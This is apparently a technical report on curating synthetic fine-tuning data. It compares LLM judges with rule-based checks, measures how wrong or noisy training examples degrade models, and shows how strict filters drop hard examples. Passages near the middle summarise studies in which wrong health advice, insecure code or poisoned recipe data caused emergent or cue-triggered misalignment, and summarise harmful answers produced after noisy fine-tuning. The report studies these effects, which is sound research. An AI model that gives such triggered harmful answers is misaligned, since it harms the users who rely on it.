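*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) presents five million synthetic programming tasks from Nvidia. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a solution and ten tests for each task, then scored the solution from 1 to 5 for meeting the requirements, logical correctness and handling of unusual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues selected four sets of 500,000 examples, each in a different way, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each set. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have more tests per problem.

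| Selection | Tests passed | Judge's score | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 72.4% | 4.42 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Failed every test | 0% | 4.22 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Passed every test | 100% | 4.53 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 70.4 |
| Judge's score of 5 | 77.4% | 5.0 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

The judge's selection did best on all four benchmarks. Its margin over random selection is small (1.9 points on HumanEval, about three of its 164 problems), but the consistency across benchmarks makes a real effect more likely.

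This win came against a weak execution check. Training on solutions that had failed every test lowered scores by only 0.3 to 2.9 points compared with random selection, so many of those solutions were probably correct. Ahmad and colleagues attribute many of the complete failures to wrong tests and timeouts. They also suggest that selecting by tests makes the set less varied, because it discards unusual tasks whose solutions may be sound. The comparison might come out differently with tests written by people or with real services to call.

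The other three experiments had a judge but no execution check to compare it with:

- *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) generated general instruction data with a first and a refined response to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini kept only the examples in which it preferred the refined one. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 4,000 of these, got 42.64% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. A word-overlap rule got 42.43% with 8,000 examples. Both beat random selection.
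- *FineInstructions* (2026) used a judge at the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. On a smaller corpus, judging raised one benchmark from 30.1 to 31.7 and lowered its harder version from 20.2 to 19.2. On a larger one, the same scores went from 33.3 to 33.0 and stayed at 21.8.
- *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) filtered human annotations, not synthetic data, for a customer-support system. The judge removed 14.3% of the examples. The system then found more of the relevant documents (up 3.8 percentage points) and cited them better (up 1.9), but its answers were no more often correct.

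These results and the 2024 study of spreadsheet formulas suggest that a judge alone can improve training data, usually by a little. They don't show that a judge can replace rules where rules are available.

### Faults that a program would find

A parser always catches a missing brace, and a schema validator always catches a missing required parameter, but a judge might miss either. None of these ablations measured how often a judge misses such faults, but the judge used by Bhushan and colleagues missed about 29% of ill-formed question-and-answer pairs, which gives some idea.

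The table below estimates how many of the examples that failed APIGen's format and execution checks would have stayed in the data if a judge with a miss rate like that had been the only check. It treats examples that passed all three of APIGen's checks as sound. The 5% rate is an assumed figure for a much better judge.

| Generator | Judge's miss rate | Faulty examples left | Share of the filtered set |
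| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 29% | 5,744 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 5% | 990 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 29% | 1,211 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 5% | 209 | 0.6% |

These figures count only the faults that a program can find, so semantic errors would add to them. Leaving out the rules would be a serious mistake with a weak generator, even if the judge were very good, but the loss is small when both the generator and the judge are good.

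A judge also can't detect some faults from the text alone. For example, a call to a weather service can look perfect even if the service has shut down or always times out, so the judge needs the execution result to catch this.

SyntheT2C includes an example of a fault that a program can detect but running the query doesn't reveal. On one of the two databases, 96% of GPT-4o's queries ran without an error, but only 62% passed the schema validator. Many of the rejected queries presumably named relationships that didn't exist, although the validator's pattern matching may have rejected some sound queries. On the other database, nearly 100% ran without an error and 83% passed the validator.

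Builders sometimes give a judge work that a program could do. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the judge's tasks included detecting runs in which an agent had touched protected files. A program could do this by comparing a log of the files each run opened with the list of protected files.

### Shared errors and changing verdicts

The OpenCodeInstruct data also shows the risk of using one model as both generator and judge. Solutions that failed every test received an average score of 4.22 out of 5, only 0.2 below the average for a random selection. Ahmad and colleagues call this tendency to approve one's own work self-consistency bias. Faulty tests explain part of the high score, so it doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the judge accepted. But even among solutions the judge gave a perfect score, 22.6% of tests failed, compared with 27.6% for the random selection. Either the judge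 missed many errors or many of the tests were wrong, and the same model both wrote the tests and judged the solutions.

An independent program doesn't reproduce the generator's misunderstandings in this way, but a test or schema that the generator creates can.

Judging the data with a different model from the one that wrote it helps, but errors remain. GENESISFUNC used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its dialogues and GPT-4o to check them. Xu and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of the dialogues contained errors after the rules and GPT-4o had checked them. More than 80% of those errors were in parameter values, as in the call for tomorrow's weather, and few were in the choice of function.

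A model judge's verdicts also vary between runs. If 6–9% of them change, as in OSReward, then in a pool of 3,450 candidates, the selection of about 200 to 310 depends on chance. A builder who saves every verdict can at least reproduce the dataset later. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces the variation but requires several times as many judge calls.

### The cost per example

The cost of one verdict is

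input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Prices vary widely between models, so this estimate uses round numbers of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the instructions and a function-calling example take 1,500 tokens and the judge writes 300, each verdict costs $0.006, half of it for the output.

| Task | Verdicts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,450 candidates, one question each | 3,450 | $21 |
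| 3,450 candidates, three questions each | 10,350 | $62 |
| Five million candidates, one question each | 5,000,000 | $30,000 |

A judge that reasons for 3,000 tokens before it answers costs $0.033 per verdict, more than five times as much. Long records also cost more. Reading a 100,000-token agent run costs at least $0.20, or about $690 for 3,450 runs.

Cost is therefore a poor reason to avoid using a judge on a few thousand short examples, even at ten times these prices. It becomes a serious concern with millions of examples or very long ones. Human review is usually far more expensive. Xu and colleagues needed about 15 hours to review the dialogues their checks had flagged, roughly four minutes each.

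### Where no rule can express correctness

For much fine-tuning data, no program could replace the judge. A parser can't determine whether advice to a grieving friend is kind, or whether a summary leaves out the main point. The alternatives are human review, which is slow, or not checking meaning at all.

Judges are also improving. Most of these ablations used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and other models that are now old, and a current model would probably miss fewer faults. It can also write and run a small program to check an example, which gives the builder an execution check as well as an opinion. Better generators make fewer mechanical mistakes, as the figures for DeepSeek-V2 show, and this further narrows the gap between using a judge alone and using a judge with rules. These improvements weaken the case against relying on a judge alone, but they are hardly a reason to remove an existing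 schema check that takes almost no compute.

It is harder to tell whether the judge has helped when the data is prose. For code or function calls, a benchmark can score the trained model without using another model as a judge. AlpacaEval and the MedSynth jury both use language models to compare answers. If the judge that filters the data and the judge that scores the trained model both rate long, confident answers higher, the score will rise whether or not the answers have improved. The tied vote of the medical professionals is a reason to include at least a small human comparison.

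Even prose usually has some features that a program can check. MedSynth's notes follow a standard medical format with four sections: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan. A few lines of code can confirm that all four are present and not empty, and that the drug doses in the note also occur in the conversation. The judge, or a doctor, has to decide whether the assessment follows from the symptoms.

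## What faulty examples cost a small fine-tuning set

Every filter misses some faulty examples, so anyone building a fine-tuning set needs to know how much damage those examples do. The most direct test is to take data believed to be sound, corrupt a known share of it, and compare a model trained on the corrupted data with one trained on the original. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 corrupted data in this way, though not all of them made the comparison.

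Their accuracy tests all used larger, noisier datasets than a typical small project has, with at least 6,000 examples and at least 10% of them corrupted. A filtered set might have 2,000 examples and a noise rate of 3.6%, as in the earlier worked example with both layers of checks. Any estimate of the accuracy lost to faulty examples in such a set is an extrapolation.

### The claimed threshold of 10–25%

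*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) makes the strongest claim, concluding that performance and safety can get worse by an order of magnitude or more once over 10–25% of the fine-tuning data is wrong.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples in each set were wrong. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in the code sets, which had only obvious ones. The errors carried over into the models' answers. A model trained mostly on obvious errors generated advice to pour water on burning oil, and one trained mostly on subtle errors generated the claim that US patents still go to the first person to invent, although the law now favours the first to file.

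Each model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). A language model then graded its answers to about 100 questions from the same field, or about 50 for the subtle errors in finance and health. The table shows the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for obvious errors and the second for subtle ones.

| Wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
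| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 22 | 41 / 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 / 67 | 77 / 84 | 90 / 85 |

Quality does not fall sharply when 10% or 25% of the training examples are wrong. The code model trained with 10% wrong examples gave slightly fewer bad answers than GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Clear damage appears at 50% when the errors are obvious and at 75% when they are subtle. A small effect at 10% is still possible, because zero bad answers in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

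The paper is inconsistent about the effects of 10–25% incorrect data. Its results section reports "insignificant effects on both technical performance and moral alignment". According to the abstract, the same amount dramatically degrades performance in the field but not alignment, and according to the conclusion, it harms both.

One measure, the number of answers given the top grade of "excellent", did fall sharply at 10%, which may explain the conclusion. This table shows that number, out of roughly 100 answers, after training with obvious errors.

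| Wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 24 | 89 | 92 | 78 |
| 10% | 20 | 16 | 42 | 9 |
| 25% | 17 | 14 | 44 | 5 |
| 50% | 18 | 17 | 32 | 6 |

In finance, the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 when 10% of the examples were wrong, and stayed at 16 when 50% were wrong. If the errors had caused the fall, five times as many should have made it worse. Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause. For example, the training answers may have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers, and the grader may have preferred the usual style.

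The study doesn't include a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples, which would settle the question. The point marked "100% correct" in its charts is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. That model already gave acceptable or better answers to 96–100% of the questions, so fine-tuning could hardly improve its answers. The paper's advice to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning may be reasonable for tasks that a model already does this well, but the study provides little evidence about tasks that it can't yet do.

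To test safety, Ouyang and colleagues asked the models questions unrelated to the training data and measured the share of answers that were harmful or malicious. In finance and law, that share was zero when up to 50% of the training examples were wrong. With 90% wrong examples, it reached 22.5% in finance and 29.7% in law for obvious errors, and 38.9% and 46.5% for subtle ones. The code models gave no such answers at any noise rate. The results for health are unknown because the table repeats the finance figures where the health figures should be. Each model was supposed to be trained three times with different random seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much the results varied.

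So the data puts the threshold for serious damage somewhere above 25%, not between 10% and 25%.

### Wrong answers and badly written questions

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the missing control by comparing every model trained on noisy data with one trained on the clean version of the same data. The models are old and mostly small: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama 2 with 7 billion. The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative (10,000 examples), answering questions about a passage (10,000) and translating English into French (20,000).

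The study corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples in one of three ways:

- **Wrong labels.** The review got the opposite label, the question got a random answer from elsewhere in the data, or the English sentence got an unrelated French one.
- **Typing errors.** About 10% of the words in the prompt had a wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter.
- **Grammar errors.** About 15% of the words in the prompt changed, for example from "is" to "are".

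The scores below are accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions and BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task and model | Clean | Wrong labels, 20% | Wrong labels, 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
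| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels lowered the score in all nine cases, by up to 7 points at 20% noise and up to 37 points at 40%. Typing and grammar errors lowered it by at most about 2 points. Typing errors improved the scores in only 12 of 27 conditions, although the paper says they mostly did. One of those 12 scores, the 44.0 for GPT-2, is probably a misprint. The unrounded figure is 43.97, but 34.97 would fit much better with the scores of 35.28 and 34.93 at the two lower noise rates.

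The comparison isn't between equal amounts of damage, since a wrong label replaced the whole answer and a typing error changed one letter in a tenth of the prompt's words. But the location of the error matters as well as its size. Because the loss excludes the prompt, the model learns to reproduce a wrong answer but not a misspelt question. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* also cites earlier work on translation by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who found that corrupted references did substantially more harm than corrupted source sentences. (Worked solutions with a wrong final answer are a more complicated case, because some of their steps may be sound.)

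The exact losses at high noise rates are unreliable. With 40% wrong labels, four Llama 2 runs on the reviews, identical except for their random seed, scored 95.7%, 85.1%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The best was as good as a run on clean data, and the worst was far below guessing. On the questions, Llama 2 scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, went further and garbled up to 100% of the instructions while leaving the answers intact. They deleted, replaced, inserted, shuffled or misspelt about a quarter of the words, or removed minor words such as "the" and "of". The training set had 122,806 examples, and the four models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The two Llama 3.1 models performed as follows on ungarbled tests.

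| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Clean instructions | All instructions garbled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| 8B, hard reasoning (BBH) | 64.5 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| 70B, hard reasoning (BBH) | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| 70B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

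The larger model gained 2 to 3.5 points from clean data and about as much from fully garbled data, which is good evidence that garbled instructions did it little harm. The evidence that they helped is weaker. The 8B model scored 3.2 points higher on hard reasoning with fully garbled instructions than with clean ones, but its scores with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of instructions garbled were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2. A real benefit would probably produce a smoother pattern. Fine-tuning the 8B model on clean data barely changed its general-knowledge score, so that test could hardly have detected any harm.

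Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled all the words in every instruction in a set of 52,002 examples. The 8B model scored 58.0 on school mathematics after training on this set, compared with 56.0 after training on the original. The model could often infer the task from the text that came with the instruction, which the researchers had not shuffled.

Some developers add this kind of noise on purpose. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) describes training on misspelt prompts with clean answers so that the model handles users' typing errors better.

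A misspelt question in a function-calling set is a minor fault as long as the call still follows from it. "Waht is weather Palo Alto today" supports the same call as the correctly spelt question. But if the garbling removes "Palo Alto", the call contains a city that isn't in the question. The check should test whether the prompt still supports the answer, even if the prompt is badly written.

### Corrupted answers in small models

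Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, corrupted only the answers. They used 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters and a set of 11,265 examples, and replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers with one of four kinds:

- the correct answer with its letters in reverse order;
- the correct answer with its words in reverse order;
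- an irrelevant answer, taken from another question;
- a counterfactual answer, which followed the format of the request but contradicted its content.

The test had 2,018 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers. Before training, the twelve models that already followed instructions averaged about 81% accuracy.

Reversed letters were the most harmful. With 25% of answers reversed, nearly all the output followed the reversed pattern and accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 45% for reversed words. That is more reversed output than one would expect, since a model that matched the proportions in its training data would reverse only a quarter of its answers. The scoring may exaggerate the damage, because the researchers turned the models' output back into normal order before grading it, which would have made any ordinary answer gibberish. A rule could easily catch reversed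 text, and few generators would write it by accident.

The other two kinds, irrelevant and counterfactual answers, resemble real faults more closely. Irrelevant answers did little harm at first, and accuracy fell gradually from 80% to zero as their share rose to 100%. At 25%, the models' answers were still about as similar to the reference answers as before training. Models picked up counterfactual answering more easily. Many often contradicted the request when only 25% of the training examples were counterfactual, and average accuracy was about 25% at higher shares. Larger models generally learned this habit better than smaller ones, so Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model at the start, had the largest drop.

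Like Ouyang and colleagues, Scaria and colleagues compared the results with models that had no further training, not with models trained on the clean set. This hardly matters for effects this large, but it means the experiment can't measure a loss of a few points.

### Random and systematic faults

Irrelevant and counterfactual answers are equally wrong, but they differ in how much their errors have in common. A fault is random if it varies unpredictably between examples, and systematic if the same kind of prompt tends to produce the same mistake. If answers habitually contradict the user, the model can learn that as a simple rule and apply it everywhere, whereas answers taken from other questions contain no pattern for it to generalise.

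Suppose 40% of the examples for some kind of question are wrong. If the wrong answers all differ, the correct answer has a 60% share and no other comes close. If they are all the same, the split is 60 to 40, and small accidents of training can determine which answer the model learns. This may be why Llama 2 was so unstable on the reviews, where the wrong labels are all the same. In translation, where the wrong sentences had nothing in common, Qwen2 and Llama 2 lost only about 2 BLEU points at the same noise rate. Whether the errors repeat isn't the whole explanation, because random wrong answers to the passage questions lowered the same two models' scores by 18 and 12 points.

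The harm from faulty examples also depends on which examples are wrong. In an additional test with GPT-2, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* compared flipping the labels of 40% of reviews at random with flipping those estimated to influence the model most. Accuracy was 82.3% with random flips and 75.5% with targeted ones. The 75.5% figure also appears in the paper's main results, so the losses reported there for reviews may overstate the effect of random errors. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which the language model BERT withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the content of each example.

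LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier, may offer some protection from random faults. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) derives a limit on how many wrong labels LoRA's narrow matrices can memorise, and argues that training learns the clean patterns before the noise. Systematic faults are themselves patterns, so this argument gives little reason to expect protection from them. The benefit is uncertain even for flipped labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise*, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning when 40% of the labels were wrong.

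The overall noise rate can hide a systematic fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set. In the 10% version, the noise rate was 10% overall but 100% among fish recipes. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers mainly when a question contained cues related to the harmful training data, and more often when that data made up a larger share of the set. A test without such cues could have missed the problem.

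The same could happen with the weather tool. If 2% of the questions don't name a city and the generator fills in "Palo Alto" every time, the noise rate is only 2%, but the training set has no examples of asking the user for the city.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, measured how much systematically bad data it takes to cause emergent misalignment, a change in a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to that data. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code it took 75%. Ouyang and colleagues used the same set size and a similar range of noise rates, but their paper doesn't include their health results, which would have been a useful comparison.

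The OpenAI researchers also tracked an internal feature of the model that is active in text by morally dubious characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, though the ordinary tests found no misaligned answers. Training can therefore begin to shift a model without changing its benchmark score. It is unclear whether a shift this small has any practical effect.

Correct data can reverse the damage quickly. A model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code returned to normal within 35 training steps, each using four examples of secure code. The researchers therefore recommend that developers prioritize checking data used near the end of training. A small fine-tuning set often comes last, so it has a large influence for its size.

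The errors that survive filtering are probably more systematic than the random errors in most of these experiments. A generator that gets one type of question wrong will do so repeatedly, and a judge with the same weakness will accept the error each time. Errors in 3% of the filtered examples could therefore do more harm than randomly flipping 3% of the labels.

### Why the size of the set matters

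At the same noise rate, faulty examples account for roughly the same share of the training updates in a small set as in a large one, if the examples are of similar length. But the number of faults often doesn't depend on the size of the set. One broken prompt might produce forty bad examples, for instance, and these make up a larger share of a small set.

Builders also tend to train on small sets for several epochs. Three epochs on 2,000 examples take as many example updates as one epoch on 6,000, but the model sees each faulty example three times and has only a third as many different correct ones to learn from. Repetition matters because neural networks tend to learn clean patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* notes from earlier research. In the paper's translation test, GPT-2, trained for 30 epochs, lost 64% of its score with 40% noise, while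 Qwen2, trained for 3, lost 5%. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that repetition makes noise more harmful.

Faulty examples may matter most for skills with few examples. Suppose that each example of a skill is wrong independently with the same probability, that all the wrong ones contain the same mistake, and that the model adopts whichever answer is more common. The table shows the chance that it adopts the wrong answer.

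| Examples of the skill | 10% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.7% |

Real models don't count votes like this, and they bring knowledge from earlier training and related skills. But the table shows how more examples can outweigh random errors at low noise rates, and why this works poorly at 40%. Function-calling sets can have few examples per tool. GENESISFUNC, the Alibaba pipeline, has 4,500 dialogues for 1,000 tools, or four or five per tool if each dialogue uses only one.

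A similar relationship holds when one estimates a quantity from n noisy measurements. The expected squared error is

E = b² + σ²/n

where σ is the spread of the random errors and b is an error that all the measurements share. Four times as much data halves the typical random error but leaves b unchanged. More data from the same generator is therefore a remedy for random faults and not for systematic ones.

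*When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?* (2025) found, in experiments on recovering a mathematical function from noisy data, that cleaning the data first helped a great deal with small and moderate samples but less as the sample grew. The experiments did not use language models, and no comparable experiment in this report varies both the noise rate and the set size when fine-tuning one.

### Quality and quantity without planted errors

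The closest evidence for language models comes from studies that sorted existing examples instead of corrupting them. In their work on classifiers that predict DeepSeek-V3's scores, Li and colleagues ranked a teacher model's solutions to maths and science problems from best to worst, then trained Llama 2 7B on the best 10%, the best 20% and so on. Performance rose at first, fell as lower-rated solutions were added, and recovered once the set was large enough. Li and colleagues conclude that quality matters most when data is scarce and that quantity may matter more in larger sets. This fits the argument about set size, but the low-rated solutions weren't necessarily wrong, because the ratings also covered fluency and level of detail.

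*STORM-BORN* (2025), a set of mathematical derivations, provides an example with even less data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B solved 7.96% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It solved 8.80% after training on 100 examples selected by people, and 5.16% after training on the full uncurated set. The gain is about 11 of the test's 1,319 problems and could easily be chance, but the loss is about 37 and probably isn't. In another comparison, however, training on 2,000 examples from the same pipeline without human validation raised the untuned model's score slightly, from 14.33% to 14.87%. The selection also favoured examples dense in reasoning, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of errors.

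More fine-tuning data can make a model worse even when all of it is correct. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. All five did best with 240 examples, and the paper reports that models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

That headline figure combines the effects of two things, the number of facts and how well the model already knew them. Ye and colleagues sorted the facts by how often the original model could complete them correctly. For Llama 3 8B, the largest drop they report comes from comparing 1,920 facts that the model never got right with 240 facts that it got right between a quarter and half of the time. The separate scores below are calculated from the differences in the paper.

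| Facts in the training set | 240 examples | 1,920 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never completed correctly before | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Completed correctly 25–50% of the time | 59.2% | 57.5% |

The larger set lowered accuracy by less than two points when the facts were partly known and by nearly nine when they were unknown. One plausible reason is that training on unknown facts taught the model to answer confidently without the knowledge to support its answers, much as an invented city teaches it to guess. When the researchers reset many of the weights that had changed most to their original values, accuracy often improved, which suggests that much of the later training did harm.

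The best size of 240 examples is specific to this task. *SFT-TA* (2025), which fine-tuned models to find themes in text, tried between 100 and 900 examples. Most of the improvement came by about 300, and performance then levelled off rather than falling.

The final case is a very small set with a suspected concentration of wrong labels. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations in which one had a single planted flaw. They ranked the pairs by how often 21 judges failed to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. They checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among those the judges failed on most often.

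Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on equal numbers of pairs from three bands: the hardest 20%, the next 20% and the remaining 60%. There were only 583 pairs in total, so each training set had at most about 117. The model trained on the easiest band scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest.

They treat this as a sign of label noise in the hardest band, but the difficulty of the pairs could also explain it. A small model may learn little from the hardest pairs even when their labels are right, and the test used only pairs with clean labels, which were mostly easier. The researchers would have to correct the labels in the hardest band and train on it again to separate the two causes.

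### The measured losses side by side

The table covers only the experiments with a known amount of noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* and Alajrami and colleagues measured losses against models trained on clean data. Ouyang and colleagues and Scaria and colleagues measured losses against models without this fine-tuning, so their figures include any effect of the fine-tuning itself. All losses are in percentage points or points on the test's scale.

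| Study | Type of noise | Noise rate | Set size | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Obviously wrong answers, systematic | 10–25% | 6,000 | Bad answers changed by −1 to +1 points |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The same | 50% | 6,000 | Bad answers rose by 6–10 points |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Subtly wrong health advice, systematic | 25% | 6,000 | Mild misalignment |
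| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Insecure code, systematic | 75% | 6,000 | Mild misalignment |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Opposite labels on reviews | 20% | 10,000 | 0.6–3.7 points |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | The same | 40% | 10,000 | 9–37 points, varying greatly between runs |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Random wrong answers to questions | 20% | 10,000 | 1.8–7.1 points |
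| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Unrelated translations, random | 20% | 20,000 | 0.1–1.3 points |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Typing or grammar errors in the prompt | 40% | 10,000–20,000 | At most 2 points, with some gains |
| Scaria and colleagues | Answers with reversed letters, systematic | 25% | 11,265 | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |
| Scaria and colleagues | Irrelevant answers, random | 25–100% | 11,265 | Gradual fall to zero accuracy |
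| Alajrami and colleagues | Garbled instructions, intact answers (Llama models) | 100% | 122,806 | From a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 3.2 points |

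## When strict filtering removes useful examples

A filter that removes faulty examples also removes some good ones, often the harder ones. A stricter filter can lower the share of faulty examples and still produce a worse training set, because the remaining examples are fewer, easier and less varied.

### Why hard examples fail more checks

*FLAMES* (2025), a study of synthetic mathematics data, tested a filter that rejects problems it classifies as unsolvable. It ran the filter on 500 real problems from the MATH benchmark. Nearly all of these problems are solvable, so nearly every rejection was a mistake.

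| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 49% |

Filtering reduced the share of the hardest problems in the set from 27% to 19%. Applying the same filter to synthetic problems produced no better models than applying simpler quality checks.

A model can't easily judge a solution to a problem it can't solve, and some models reject solutions when they are uncertain. In *RIDE* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged two models' solutions to mathematics questions without seeing the correct answers. For one of those models, about 98% of the solutions GPT-5-mini accepted were correct, but it rejected about 21% of the correct solutions.

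Generated tests can also reject correct answers. The question "What is the weather in Palo Alto today?" has one correct call, but "Is it warmer in Palo Alto or Paris?" needs two, in either order. A test that requires the Palo Alto call first will reject correct answers that start with Paris. Harder tasks have more valid solutions and more edge cases, so generated tests for them are more likely to be wrong.

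The effect grows with the number of tests. Suppose a generated test wrongly fails a sound solution 2% of the time on easy problems and 15% of the time on hard ones, and that a faulty solution passes a weak test 60% of the time and a strong one 30% of the time. If the tests err independently, the filter accepts these shares of solutions:

| Requirement | Sound, easy | Sound, hard | Faulty, weak tests | Faulty, strong tests |
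| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the only test | 98% | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Pass all four tests | 92% | 52% | 13% | 1% |
| Pass at least three of four | 99.8% | 89% | 48% | 8% |

Requiring all four passes discards nearly half of the correct solutions to hard problems. Allowing one failure recovers most of those discarded solutions, but when the tests are weak, it also lets in almost half of the incorrect ones.

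Some rejected hard examples are flawed. *SPARQ* (2025) generated mathematics problems and found that the ones its solver rarely solved could be noisier, although training on them did not lower performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which problems were valid and may have made more mistakes on the hard ones.

Filtering can also favor hard examples over easy ones. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) used a model to review 31,777 question-and-answer pairs about German law. The model kept 23,905, including all 441 of the hardest. It rejected mostly easy pairs, many of them redundant paraphrases. The hard pairs may have been good, or the model may have been unable to find their faults.

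### Relaxing the tests for code

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the most detail in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on synthetic programming problems, mixed with a fixed set of public code examples and a few examples unrelated to code. DeepSeek-V3 normally wrote the problems, solutions and tests. Most comparisons used 70,000 synthetic examples each. Scores are the percentage of benchmark problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over three training runs, and the points below are percentage points.

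They generated tests in three ways:

- **Minimal.** The model saw only the problem.
- **Structured.** The model also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and wrote new tests for edge cases and untested logic.
- **Contrastive.** The model saw several candidate solutions and wrote tests that at least one of them would fail.

When solutions had to pass every test, using structured tests instead of minimal tests improved the model by about 3 points, and contrastive tests added about 1 more. The best model scored about 7 points above the base model.

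Adding more tests of the same kind was less useful. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Another model rated the difficulty of the surviving problems, and the hard ones disappeared fastest as the number of tests rose.

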